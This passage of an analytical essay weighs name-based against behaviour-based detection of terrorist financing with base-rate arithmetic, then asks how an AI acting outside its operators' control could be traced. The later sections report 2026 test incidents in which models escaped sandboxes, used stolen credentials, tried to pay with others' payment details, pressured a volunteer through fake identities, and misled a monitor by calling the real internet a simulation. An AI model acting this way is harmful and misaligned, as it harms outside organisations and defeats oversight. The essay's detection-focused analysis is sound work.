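Such cases seem to be uncommon. In fiscal 2025, 15.1 percent of the FBI's active international terrorism investigations had links to SARs or cash reports, the lowest share among the five FBI programmes that FinCEN lists. Public corruption had the next lowest share, 27.4 percent, and organised drug crime had the highest, 47.6 percent. That year, 279 subjects in the terrorism programme appeared in 636 SARs.

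A link means only that a report names someone whom the FBI is investigating. The bank may have filed it years earlier for another reason, or because the FBI had asked about the customer. The Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigation branch is the only agency for which FinCEN also reports how many cases began with a filing. Based on the figures given earlier, about one in eight of its linked cases did. At the same ratio, only about 2 percent of the FBI's terrorism investigations would have begun with a bank's filing. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower, because tax investigators use financial records quite differently, but it can't exceed 15.1 percent, the share of investigations with a link, unless the FBI's count omits some filings that started cases.

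FinCEN also surveyed people who search its database, and 86 percent of those who answered said the data had been used to open a new investigation or examination. This is consistent with the evidence above, because an investigator who has opened one case from an SAR and 50 from other sources could still answer yes. The survey also covers every kind of crime, and FinCEN warns that the response rate was low.

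### Gordon's study of terrorism prosecutions

Gordon, a law professor, tried to find out what banks could have seen in the accounts of people who were later prosecuted. The US Department of Justice gave the project a list of 230 cases in which prosecutors had alleged some involvement in terrorism, and the researchers later added 33 more. They left out the September 11 case because the 9/11 Commission had already studied it. Many of the cases were charged as other offenses, such as immigration fraud or making false statements, so not every case on the list would count as a confirmed case of terrorism.

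The researchers identified 47 cases that might involve terrorist financing and either a bank or a money-transfer agent. They narrowed these to 30 that seemed to involve a regulated institution, and found enough information about the transactions in 24 of those.

In 16 of the 24 cases, the transactions resembled known money-laundering methods. Three more seemed to involve money diverted from charities. Only one showed a pattern that suggested terrorist financing rather than laundering. Only three of the 16 cases seemed to involve the proceeds of crime, so terrorists apparently use launderers' methods even when their money is clean. They may want to hide where the money comes from or who finally receives it.

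These results are more encouraging for seedless detection than the failed attempts to profile terrorists. A bank watching for laundering might have flagged two-thirds of these customers. It could not have told them from launderers, but it could have reported them and left the police to investigate.

There are two reasons for caution. Gordon's team started with people prosecutors had already identified, and did not test how many innocent customers would have looked the same. The team also lacked the banks' information about each customer's normal activity, so it had to make what Gordon calls "educated guesses" about whether a payment was unusual.

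The study was also meant to find out whether banks had reported these customers, and why, which would have been the best available test of whether cases begin with names. The banks refused to hand over their records. Justice Department officials were prepared to release the SARs with innocent people's details removed, but FinCEN then issued a rule, final in December 2010, that barred anyone in or out of government from revealing that an SAR existed. Gordon therefore could not determine how many of the 30 cases a bank had reported, or how many began with a bank's report.

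Even so, only 30 of 263 cases, or about one in nine, seemed to involve both terrorist financing and a regulated institution. That puts a rough upper limit on how many cases banks could have started by detecting terrorist financing, since they could hardly have detected financing that didn't pass through them. Bank reports about something unrelated, such as loan fraud, could have started some of the other cases.

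Gordon also describes evidence from outside the United States. In 2007 a monitoring team that reports to the UN Security Council observed that only a small proportion of suspicious transaction reports related to terrorist financing, and that hardly any were associated with al-Qaeda. A year later the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, published its most comprehensive study of terrorist financing until then. The study was meant to help banks recognise unusual transactions, but according to Gordon its cases dealt almost entirely with people and organisations already identified as having terrorist connections. One of its warning signs was media coverage of the account holder.

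That is good evidence that published cases tend to involve known names, but it doesn't show that the names were known at the start. By the time a case is published, the authorities have usually identified everyone in it. Some of those people may have been unknown to the police when a bank first reported them.

### Which versions of the claim hold up

In the year after September 11, most terrorism-related reports from American banks began with a known name, but by FinCEN's classification most reports in the next 21 months did not. The share that did was probably higher than the 80 percent figure suggests, because two institutions filed many of the reports and some follow-up reports may have started from police inquiries. Nobody can extend the series from SARs alone, since sanctions matches have gone to a different office since the end of 2004.

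Even the early majority is weak evidence that names are the better way to find terrorists. If a government sends banks 1,000 names, the banks will search for all of them and report whatever they find, including namesakes and people who have done nothing new. The number of reports then depends largely on the length of the list.

The claim about hits is more plausible but harder to check. FinCEN's last sample had four unprompted reports for each prompted one, so prompted reports would have to prove right more than four times as often for most hits to have begun with a name. That wouldn't be surprising, given how many of the unprompted reports described fraud or foreign customers. The nearest comparison is the Dutch taskforce. The authorities classed its reports as suspicious three to six times as often as ordinary ones, although that ratio probably overstates how much better the taskforce's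 reports were.

Counting hits also unfairly favors lists, because if being on a sanctions list counts as evidence of terrorism, every correct match is a hit by definition. A fair count would require evidence beyond the listing itself and would leave out cases in which the bank merely confirmed that a known person had an account. Even then, most hits probably began with a name, because nearly all the published cases involve people with known connections, and confirmed successes that began without a name are very scarce. The evidence doesn't justify estimating a percentage.

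The public record is too thin to show whether most cases in which money gave investigators their first lead began with a known name. The FBI's investigation, whose outcome is unknown, shows that unprompted suspicion can start a terrorism inquiry. Travel by foreign fighters may be an exception in which behaviour reveals more. Most of the successes credited to names come from investigations already under way, in which bank records revealed more accounts or associates, so they do not show that a name on a list led investigators to a plot they hadn't known about.

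Secrecy could distort the record in either direction. An intelligence service that learned a name from an informant has good reason to hide how the case began, so the public may never hear of many successes that started with a name. FinCEN, by contrast, publicises cases that bank reports helped to start. But under its 2010 rule, a bank's report on a stranger's odd transfers could lead to an investigation and a terrorism conviction without anyone being allowed to say that the bank had filed it.

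## Why is an unknown terrorist so hard to pick out?

Terrorists are so rare that even an excellent test of behaviour would flag far more innocent customers than guilty ones. This partly explains why so few confirmed successes began without a named suspect.

### A very good test of 50 million people

Suppose a country has 50 million bank customers, and 500 of them are terrorist suspects. A program examines everyone's transactions. It flags 99 percent of the suspects and only 1 percent of everyone else.

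The program flags 495 of the 500 suspects, but it also flags 1 percent of the other 49,999,500 customers, or about 500,000 innocent people. Only about one in 1,000 flagged customers is a suspect.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer in a form that is easier to reuse:

odds after an alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

There are 500 suspects and 49,999,500 innocent customers, so before the test the odds that a customer is a suspect are 1 to 99,999. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often an alert fires on a suspect as on an innocent customer, or 99 ÷ 1 = 99. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the odds after an alert, which are 99 to 99,999, or about 1 to 1,010.

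For one alert in ten to be right, the odds after an alert must be 1 to 9, which by the same rule requires a likelihood ratio of about 11,000. Catching the last five suspects would barely raise this ratio, so the program would have to cut its false alarms from one innocent customer in 100 to about one in 11,000.

A leaked American programme suggests ratios of this size may be possible. McKendrick (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism*, describes SKYNET, which the National Security Agency reportedly used in 2007 to look for terrorist couriers in the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan. At a setting that found half the known couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.008 percent of other users. That is a likelihood ratio of 50 ÷ 0.008, or 6,250. In the invented country, a program with the same detection and error rates would flag 250 suspects and 4,000 innocent customers,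 so about one alert in 17 would be right.

McKendrick calculates that SKYNET's error rate implies some 15,000 false identifications, but that calculation uses Pakistan's whole population. Among the 55 million phone users, the number would be about 4,400. The error rate may also make the model look more accurate than it is, because the NSA had only a small group of known couriers and measured how well the model found people like them. Phone records also contain information that a bank doesn't have, such as whom a customer calls.

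### What a seed changes

Now suppose investigators run the original program only on the associates of a known suspect, and that one in 100 of them is involved. The starting odds are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is still 99, so the odds after an alert are even, which means half the alerts are right.

| Whom the program tests | Odds before an alert | Odds after an alert | Share of alerts that are right |
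|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 million customers | 1 to 99,999 | 1 to 1,010 | 0.1% |
| Associates, if one in 1,000 is involved | 1 to 999 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Associates, if one in 100 is involved | 1 to 99 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Associates, if one in ten is involved | 1 to 9 | 11 to 1 | 92% |

The program recognises terrorists equally well in every row. If one associate in 100 is involved, the seed raises the starting odds about 1,000-fold, and the program then raises the odds about another 100-fold.

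Suppose investigators use a behavioural test on 1,000 associates of known suspects. The test lets them concentrate on about 20 people, and they find ten terrorists. They find none when they use the same test on the general public. The seeded success still shows that the test can work. It failed with the public because terrorists are much rarer there than among the suspects' associates.

The one-in-100 figure is an assumption. It might be too low for people who opened accounts with a suspect and gave the same address, and it is surely too high for everyone who uses the same remittance shop as a suspect. For people with no link to a known suspect, the starting odds remain about 1 to 99,999.

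### Jonas and Harper's argument

Jonas and Harper made a similar calculation in 2006. They imagined a medical test for a disease that one American in 1,000 has. The test would also detect 99 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. Testing all 300 million Americans would find 297,000 of the 300,000 patients, but it would also send nearly three million healthy people for a biopsy. A test with the same error rates for the 19 hijackers of September 11 would find at most those 19 people and flag about three million innocent ones.

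The calculation is one part of a longer argument against using data mining to find unknown terrorists:

1. There are too few attacks for a model to learn from.
2. Terrorists plan each attack differently, so there is no stable pattern to learn.
3. Without a pattern, investigators can only look for unusual behaviour, and most unusual behaviour is innocent.
4. The false alarms would use up investigators' time and expose millions of innocent people to surveillance.
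5. Investigators should therefore follow links from known suspects instead.

This is a strong argument against a program that searches the whole population once and sends investigators after everyone it flags. In *On the Efficacy of Data Mining for Security Applications*, the data-mining specialist Ted Senator replied that Jonas and Harper had refuted only "a particular design choice". Whether a better design would avoid their objections depends on which of their premises we consider.

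### Too few attacks to learn from

Companies that model shoppers have millions of examples to learn from, and even those that look for card fraud have many thousands a year. There are far fewer examples of terrorism. Gordon's study of American terrorism prosecutions produced only 24 usable cases.

A shortage of cases also makes it hard to check whether a model works. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, examined this problem for the Pentagon in *Rare Events* (2009). The report concluded that "it is simply not possible to validate" predictive models of rare events that have not occurred, and that nobody should rely on an unvalidated model.

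Testing a model on past attacks can easily mislead researchers. If the model does badly, they may adjust it and test it again on the same attacks until it has in effect memorised the answers. They may also publicise only their successes. JASON points out that a model with 1 percent accuracy can still produce a correct prediction if someone uses it to make 100 predictions. In 2015 a start-up called PredictifyMe claimed that its model could predict suicide attacks with 72 percent accuracy. According to McKendrick, the claim can't be validated, and the company later collapsed.

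JASON was writing about catastrophes such as a nuclear or biological attack, which have little or no history. Its objection is weaker for terrorist financing, because investigators have some past cases. But they would still struggle to measure how many terrorists a model misses, as the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) explains. Investigators can check a sample of the people a model flags and count the innocent ones. To count the terrorists it missed, they would have to investigate the people it cleared, and in the invented country they could check a million of those without finding a terrorist.

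The best reply is to look for the parts of a plot. Attacks are rare, but Senator points out that they all involve common activities such as financing, recruiting and acquiring materials. A bank could use ordinary laundering cases to learn how people hide the source of money, then look for the same behaviour alongside other signs of a plot. The National Research Council gives the example of a group whose members each buy a harmless amount of a chemical. Software with data on their contacts can add up the group's purchases and flag a dangerous total.

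*JASON Cautions on Predicting Terrorist Events* (Aftergood, 2009) reports that JASON's scientists thought it might be useful to assume that rare events are related to more frequent ones that researchers can model reliably. They used earthquakes to illustrate a difficulty with this assumption. If large and small earthquakes begin in the same way, a small tremor doesn't show which kind is coming. This matters less to a bank, because uncovering a small plot would be useful too.

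Investigators also have much more data than they did in 2006. McKendrick argues that phone records, location tracking, purchases and social media have made it plausible to analyse a whole population's routine activity. That should help a model learn what ordinary customers do, but it doesn't supply many more examples of terrorists. Senator hoped that future methods would learn from very few examples. AI has since improved enough that a model can work from an analyst's written description of a plot. There seems to be no public test of how well this works on real terrorists' accounts, so the shortage of examples still makes it hard to know whether to trust the result.

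### Patterns that change

Unlike earthquakes, terrorists can also change their behaviour once they know what investigators are looking for. JASON imagines an airport with cameras that recognise everyone on a watchlist. If terrorists knew about the cameras, or merely assumed they existed, they could defeat them with a simple disguise.

Senator replies that an old method remains dangerous if nobody is watching for it. When he wrote, passengers still had to take off their shoes at airports, although there had been no publicised shoe-bomb attempt for some time. Without the inspections, someone might have tried again. Watching for known methods also forces terrorists to invent new ones, and they are unlikely to get everything right at first. The National Research Council agrees that having to invent new methods would put them at a significant disadvantage.

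A group might instead try to find out what the system flags. In a strategy called Carnival Booth, which Senator discusses, terrorists send recruits on harmless flights to see whom airport security selects for extra screening, then assign the attack to someone who is rarely selected. This requires several recruits, any of whom might behave nervously and attract attention. A group could try something similar by opening several bank accounts, but it would learn less, because a bank is not allowed to tell customers that it has reported them.

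These replies are good reasons to keep looking for known patterns, mainly because doing so makes terrorism harder. They give much less reason to expect that this will find a capable person who works alone and invents a new method. Senator calls this the most serious criticism and concedes that such a person would probably escape detection.

### Unusual customers and weak signals

Most unusual behaviour is innocent because ordinary people often visit new places, make larger withdrawals than usual and buy things they have never bought before. The National Research Council adds that the more characteristics a program considers at once, the more likely a person's combination of them is to look unusual.

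Suppose a program checks 20 unrelated features of each customer and treats the most extreme 1 percent on each feature as unusual. About 18 percent of customers will be unusual in at least one way, or nine million people in a country with 50 million customers. With 100 features, the share rises to 63 percent.

The program can do much better if it requires several signs to occur together, each more common among terrorists than among other customers. Suppose there are four such signs, each ten times as common among terrorists. If they are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 10,000. That is almost enough for one alert in ten to be correct, even though each sign is weak by itself.

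Real signs are rarely independent. Selling possessions, closing an account, ending rent payments and buying a one-way ticket might each be more common among people leaving to join a terrorist group, but emigrants often do all four. Once the bank has seen one of these signs, the other three add little evidence, so the combined ratio could be much closer to 10 than to 10,000. The bank would also need past cases to work out how common each sign is among terrorists.

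Another reply is that a program can rank people without accusing anyone. According to the National Research Council, most data-mining techniques already work this way, and people decide how far down the list to investigate. The council considered it neither feasible nor desirable to use "automated terrorist identification", in which a program searches large databases for any anomalous pattern that might indicate a plot. But it saw value in using patterns to help people decide where to send scarce investigators.

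JASON describes how astronomers score the risk that an asteroid will hit the Earth. They publish each score and update it as they measure the orbit more accurately. The score usually rises a little and then drops to zero, so the public gets used to small risks and isn't suddenly alarmed. An investigator could similarly treat a customer's score as a reason to gather a little more information. But an astronomer can keep observing an asteroid until it is clear whether it will hit, whereas an investigator might watch a bank account for years and still not know what its owner intends.

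Ranking helps only if real suspects are concentrated near the top. If the program in the original example can't put its 500,000 alerts in any useful order, investigators with time for 1,000 of them will find one suspect on average. Ranking may be more useful when everyone on the list is already a suspect. McKendrick's example of how algorithms prioritise terrorist suspects is an experimental one that, before the 2017 Manchester bombing, identified the bomber as worth closer investigation. Because it was prioritising suspects, we can learn little from it about finding an unknown terrorist.

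### The cost of false alarms

Whether 500,000 false alarms are too many depends on what happens after each one. Jonas and Harper note that more than 90 percent of the people direct marketers choose to contact don't buy anything. Marketers accept this because a wasted letter may cost them only a dollar. A terrorism investigation costs far more and can harm an innocent person.

Spending 40 hours on each alert in the invented country would take investigators about 20 million hours, or a year's work for some 11,000 people. Spending half an hour on each would take 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 140 people. Software that can read and summarise an account may reduce the work further. Jonas and Harper's objection about investigators' time is therefore much weaker if quick checks come first. JASON similarly said that one false alarm a month about an attack might be reasonable if it only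 prompts the use of better and more expensive tools.

Senator considers 3,000 suspects among 300 million people. A single test that is 99.9 percent accurate would flag about 100 innocent people for every suspect. Senator instead starts with a high-risk group, made up of 5 percent of the population, in which suspects are ten times as common, then applies two independent tests that are 99 and 99.9 percent accurate.

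If "ten times" means ten times the national average, the high-risk group contains 15 million people, including 1,500 suspects. The first test flags about 1,485 suspects and 150,000 innocent people. The second test keeps nearly all of those suspects but only about 150 of the innocent people, so nine in ten of the remaining alerts are correct.

The improvement is very large, but half the suspects are outside the high-risk group. Senator's design is meant to find them by following links from the people it catches, and he expects it to detect almost all groups of reasonable size. It would still miss a lone suspect outside the high-risk group.

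Taipale described a similar design to the US Senate in 2007. Harper (2007), in *Written Questions for Jim Harper*, responded that starting with a high-risk group looked like "cheating", because researchers can't assume they know which population terrorists are in. This criticism is too harsh if investigators have real evidence about the group. But Harper is right that they must first obtain that evidence, and choosing the wrong group would exclude the terrorists before the tests began.

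Harper also objected to recovering missed suspects through their links to "true positives", since in practice nobody would know which positives were true. This objection is weaker, because once a thorough investigation confirms that someone is a terrorist, investigators can use that person as a seed and follow the links as usual. Harper's broader suspicion that link analysis accounts for most of the detection is harder to dismiss, since Senator himself concluded that following connections from known suspects "matters more" than searching for patterns.

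The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the two tests are independent. Suppose the program flags a student for receiving money from abroad and paying for flying lessons, and an analyst then spends half an hour looking at the same transactions. The analyst may find them suspicious for the same reasons, in which case the second check adds little. To do better, the analyst needs new information, such as the student's travel records or an interview.

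The easiest new information to get is often whether the government already has a file on the customer. Checking for a file could quickly remove most false alarms, but it would also clear a terrorist the authorities had never heard of. A search that began without a name would then find only people with some connection to a name already on file.

Searches that begin with a name also produce false alarms, as when the FBI traced the transactions of potential terrorists who turned out to be innocent. The Noisy Channel's *NRC Report*, a blog post about the National Research Council's study, argues that data mining should be judged by whether it works better than the alternatives. That is the right comparison for deciding how to spend investigators' time. Checking a list of a suspect's associates will usually be a better use of that time than checking the program's 500,000 alerts, but investigators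 may have no such list for the next attacker.

### Why banks can catch card fraud

Banks use data mining to find stolen cards among millions of customers. Jonas and Harper, and the National Research Council, accept that this works, but it is easier than finding terrorists for several reasons.

Fraud is much more common. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a test with a likelihood ratio of 99 will be right about once in 11 alerts, compared with once in 1,000 for the terrorists in the earlier example. The bank also has thousands of past frauds to learn from.

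A bank can easily check a card-fraud alert by asking the cardholder, who usually knows the answer and has every reason to give it truthfully. Each answer also gives the bank another correctly labelled example, which it can use to improve the system. Asking the customer is less useful for a terrorist-financing alert, because a terrorist has reason to lie.

A bank looking for card fraud can tolerate both false alarms and missed frauds. A false alarm annoys a customer whose card stops working for an hour, and a missed fraud costs the bank some money. But a missed terrorist could kill many people, so investigators are tempted to lower the threshold for an alert, which produces even more false alarms.

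Card fraud is also easier to detect because a thief usually shops differently from the card's owner, and the bank has months or years of the owner's spending for comparison. When a terrorist uses his own account, there is no change of user to detect. A fraudulent payment is itself a crime, whereas a terrorist's plane ticket may be an ordinary purchase.

### Two customers with identical records

Suppose one of the September 11 hijackers and 2,000 genuine students have identical bank records, with the same amounts arriving from abroad on the same dates and the same spending. A program that uses only those records must give all 2,001 people the same score, so it can flag either everyone or no one. If it instead picks one person at random, it has a 1 in 2,001 chance of choosing the hijacker.

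Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. The likelihood ratio for a particular record is:

likelihood ratio = chance that a terrorist has this record ÷ chance that an innocent customer has it

If the record is equally common in both groups, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Better software can estimate the ratio more accurately, but no advance in AI can make the record itself more informative.

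Two customers' records almost never match line by line. One student buys lunch on Tuesday and another on Wednesday, so with enough detail a program can tell any two customers apart. A difference helps identify terrorists only if they tend to share it, and nobody expects that of the day they buy lunch. Some differences may be informative, such as paying for flying lessons, but the program still has to separate the terrorist from everyone else who is learning to fly.

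A commenter on The Noisy Channel gives the example of a farmer who buys a lot of fertiliser and a friend who rents a van. Both transactions are common. They look strange only when the two men load the van with a bomb, and by then it is too late for data mining. An intercepted phone call could reveal the plan earlier, but it would not appear in their bank records.

The government suspected Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar partly because of surveillance of a terrorist planning meeting in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000.

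## What could serve as a known name for an AI acting on its own?

The surveillance in Kuala Lumpur was useful because the government could link what it learned to two men with names and passports. An AI actor (an AI system that acquires or spends money outside its operators' control) would have no passport or birth record. If it were new, it would also have no criminal history or known associates, and no government would have listed it. Banks open accounts for people and companies, so any bank account it used would be in somebody else's name, though it could also use a cryptocurrency wallet, which doesn't require a name.

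An account, an address or a wallet can serve as the seed for an AI acting on its own, and the AI needs some of these to operate. It has to run on somebody's computers, gain access to them, and get its money from somewhere. Each of these steps may leave a record that connects the AI with something already on file.

A bank can use that record only if it contains something the bank also stores. A card number or an email address might match a customer, but the name of an AI model won't. Since 2016 FinCEN has asked banks to include IP addresses, which identify internet connections, in reports about cybercrime, so some banks may be able to match those too.

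### How the 2026 incidents came to light

In 2026 several organisations disclosed that AI models had entered outside companies' systems, or tried to, during cybersecurity tests. These incidents are the best evidence so far of what traces an AI acting on its own might leave, though they are imperfect evidence because the models were working on tasks that testers had set.

In the largest incident, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's anomaly-detection software flagged the intrusion. The company then used AI to examine more than 17,000 recorded events and extract "indicators of compromise", technical traces that others can use to recognise the same attacker. It also told law enforcement. But when it announced the attack on July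 16, it didn't know which model was responsible.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on July 19. While investigating, it found credentials (passwords and tokens that give access to an account) and contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. On July 20 it concluded that its models' activity was probably related to the attack. Hugging Face had therefore found the attacker from behaviour alone, and the credentials seem to have helped connect the two companies' records afterwards.

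OpenAI might have been able to warn Hugging Face much earlier. On May 26, other OpenAI agents (AI models that take actions on a computer) found six Hugging Face users' tokens on the internet and used them to create a repository on the site. At about that time, an OpenAI team noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. The team may not have known about the tokens, and OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July attack. Still, with a warning in May, Hugging Face could have started looking for misuse of its users' tokens more than six weeks before the attack.

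OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to check its own tests. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23 and found three incidents by the next day. It reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models had done, and found nothing else as serious.

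The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed its incident faster. On July 28 its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* says that staff stopped the tests within about an hour, although the activity had begun three days earlier. In ten of 122 test runs, agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Most of these actions came from Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model.

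Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents, both in tests run by Irregular, the security company that also tested Anthropic's models in its cases. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) quotes Irregular as linking Meta's incident to the test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week before. According to Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026), Google's models entered three companies' systems in May, but Google confirmed this only in September, after a newspaper had reported it.

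Anthropic could find its incidents months later because it had kept transcripts of everything its models did. If someone stole a model, or the model copied itself to other computers, the developer would have no transcripts of what that copy did. Investigators would have to rely more on what victims noticed, and at least two of the victims in Anthropic's cases had noticed nothing.

### What investigators could have passed to a bank

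The incident that came closest to involving money began when Anthropic's testers asked Claude Mythos 5 to hack a fictional company. They told the model it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. The model decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an account to do that, the account required an email address, and the first email providers it tried asked for a phone number.

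To pay for a phone number, the model tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency, but it got no money from either. Eventually it registered with a free email address and published the package, which 15 real systems installed. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour.

Investigators could have taken several details from this episode:

- The payment credentials would lead a processor to the account that the model had tried to use. But its owner would presumably be a victim, and the attempts to pay had failed, so there was no money to follow.
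- The email address would be a better seed. If the model had also used it to open an account at a cryptocurrency exchange, the exchange could have found that account. Nothing suggests that it did.
- The PyPI account and the malicious package could help PyPI recognise another attempt, and Anthropic gave PyPI's staff the relevant indicators. A bank has nothing to compare them with.

In the British incident, an agent created several fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used them to press a volunteer to approve malicious code. The volunteer refused. The agent also left behind accounts and instructions for reusing them, which later agents found and used. OpenAI's agents similarly shared stolen credentials on an improvised message board.

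An AI actor might therefore have other agents as associates. A shared account could connect two of them, as a shared address connected al-Hazmi with Hanjour. This wouldn't always help, since each model in Anthropic's four incidents worked alone.

No model seems to have completed a payment or opened a bank account in any of these incidents. Investigators had many seeds that security companies could use, but a bank could have used only the few that customers also give it, such as email addresses.

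Public registers of AI incidents don't fill this gap. In the OECD's register, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) describes how Claude models entered three organisations' systems because of misconfigured tests. That is useful to researchers and regulators, but a bank can't screen its customers against a description of an event.

### Five possible seeds

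The 2026 incidents involved too little money to show everything that might identify an AI actor with funds. The table compares the most plausible identifiers.

| Possible seed | Who would have it first | When it would become available | Who could match it | How long it would stay useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's report of an escape or theft | The developer | When the developer notices, which could take days or months | Mainly cloud companies and other developers | The warning lasts, but technical details soon go out of date |
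| Cloud account or access key | The cloud company or the account's owner | When someone notices the misuse | Other online services, or a bank if there are billing details | Days for a key, years for billing records |
| Wallet from an earlier incident | The victim, an exchange or a blockchain-analysis company | After the first payment that someone identifies | Cryptocurrency exchanges | Old payments stay visible, but new ones may go elsewhere |
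| Stolen identity | The victim or the victim's bank | When the victim reports it | Banks and card companies | Days for a card number, years for a name |
| Human helper already on file | The police, an intelligence service or a bank | Possibly years before the AI actor exists | Banks, through ordinary screening and police requests | Decades |

A developer's report is like a tip that an unnamed terrorist has entered the country. Investigators learn that there is someone to look for, but they need more details to find an account. The report may also come late. When Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems would have caught the PyPI incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. It read the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, and accepted that description. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the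 monitor only the model's actions, the monitor flagged about half of them.

Cloud accounts are promising but can point to the wrong person. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into four accounts at four online services. One account was at Modal, a company that rents out computing. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a Modal customer had set up an interface that let anyone on the internet run code, and the agent used it. If investigators had sent that customer's name to every bank in America, they might have got accurate matches, but the person matched would have been a victim.

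A cloud account would be much more useful if the AI actor had paid for it. In the tests, the models had little need to buy computing because the testers supplied it. An AI actor outside its developer's control would have to pay for its computers, persuade someone else to pay, or use them without permission. If it paid, the cloud company could link evidence that an AI was running on its machines to a particular card, bank account or wallet, which is a more direct link between technical and financial evidence than any other candidate offers.

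A wallet is the only candidate in the table that might belong to the AI actor alone. It could also be flagged before anyone knew an AI was involved. If a wallet received stolen money, a blockchain-analysis company could label it as a thief's, and exchanges could then screen for it in the usual way. A stolen identity could likewise be flagged, since a bank can act on a report of fraud without knowing who or what committed it.

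Mythos 5's behaviour in training gives some reason to expect an AI actor to use other people's identities. In a simulated task, it used a colleague's credit card to buy a ticket, reasoning that this was acceptable because the environment wasn't real. If someone reported a real card stolen, the bank would cancel it, and investigators could check where else it had been used. Invented identities are harder to match because they have no real owner who might notice and report the misuse. The fake people in the British incident could have become seeds only after someone recognised they were fake.

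A human helper is the kind of known name that best fits the existing system. If the helper is already on a watchlist, screening and chaining work as usual. But someone who helps an AI actor may have no record and may not know who is giving the instructions. Investigators who did find the helper might assume the helper was in charge, since bank records show who owns an account but not who decides how to use it.

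Nobody has a file on a new AI actor itself, but there is often a seed among the accounts and people it depends on. Apart from a helper already on file, however, most of these seeds become available only after the AI actor has done something that somebody noticed. By contrast, the government had grounds to suspect al-Mihdhar 20 months before the September 11 attacks.

### Giving AI systems identities in advance

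One way to get a seed sooner is to give AI agents identities before anything goes wrong. In 2024 Alan Chan and other researchers proposed attaching an identifier to each running copy of an AI system. Someone dealing with the system could use the identifier to look up information such as who was responsible for the system and whether it had been involved in past incidents. A bank could refuse instructions from an agent whose identifier had been withdrawn, and search its records for the agent's other activity.

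Official standards for identifying AI agents are at an early stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper on how organisations might identify these agents and control what they are allowed to do.

Payment networks have moved faster because they want agents to shop for their customers. In April 2025, Mastercard announced Agent Pay, which registers and verifies agents and gives each one a token that stands in for the customer's card number. Visa followed in October 2025 with its Trusted Agent Protocol, under which an approved agent signs its requests with a cryptographic key and the shop checks the signature. Both networks handled real purchases by agents before the end of 2025.

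These schemes would help investigators most if a registered agent later went out of control. Its token or key would be an excellent seed, because the network could find every purchase the agent had made with it and see which customer had authorised them. The schemes cover card purchases, so they would help less with bank transfers or cryptocurrency.

Cloud companies could also verify their customers' identities, much as banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to do this for foreign customers. The rule would require them to collect details such as names, email addresses, IP addresses and means of payment, which investigators would need to link a cloud account to a bank account. The department had not finalized the rule by the start of 2026.

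Even a strict version would identify the customer, but not necessarily whoever was using the computers. If Modal had verified its customer's identity perfectly, the agent would still have been running code in that customer's account. The check would have helped investigators by telling them quickly whom to call, but it wouldn't have given them a suspect's name.

### Who would register

Registering agents will identify only those that comply, such as a company's shopping assistant, and will miss an AI actor trying to avoid attention.

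Supporters can reply that registration still leaves fewer accounts to search. Suppose software operates a million accounts, and ten of these belong to AI actors. Before registration, one account in 100,000 is a target. If 99 percent of the legitimate accounts register and none of the AI actors' accounts do, about 10,000 legitimate accounts and the ten targets remain unregistered, so about one in 1,000 of the remaining accounts is a target.

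An AI actor is then 100 times as likely as a legitimate agent to be unregistered, a likelihood ratio about as good as that of the earlier test for terrorists. If only half of the legitimate agents register, the ratio falls to 2. And if half the AI actors operate through agents that somebody else has registered, a search of the unregistered accounts will miss that half.

The reply also assumes that a bank knows which accounts are run by software. Suppose the million software-run accounts are among 50 million at the country's banks, and the banks can't tell them from accounts run by people. Setting aside the 990,000 registered agents would still leave about 49 million accounts to search for the same ten AI actors. Registration would barely narrow the search unless the banks could recognise an unregistered agent from how it used its account.

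## Could an AI with no record be noticed from its transactions alone?

Companies and individuals already let AI agents spend money for them, so a bank that found every software-run account would still have to pick out the few whose spending nobody had authorised.

### Ten AI actors among 10 million agents

Suppose legitimate AI agents run 10 million accounts and AI actors run 10 accounts. A program that examines how each account behaves flags 99 percent of the AI actors' accounts and 0.1 percent of the legitimate agents' accounts. That would produce about 10 true alerts and 10,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in 1,000 would be correct.

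This result matches the example of 500 terrorists among 50 million bank customers because the program wrongly flags innocent accounts a tenth as often, but its targets are ten times rarer. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| What changes | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| The program finds only half of the AI actors | 5 | 10,000 | 0.05% |
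| AI actors run 1,000 accounts instead of ten | 990 | 10,000 | 9% |
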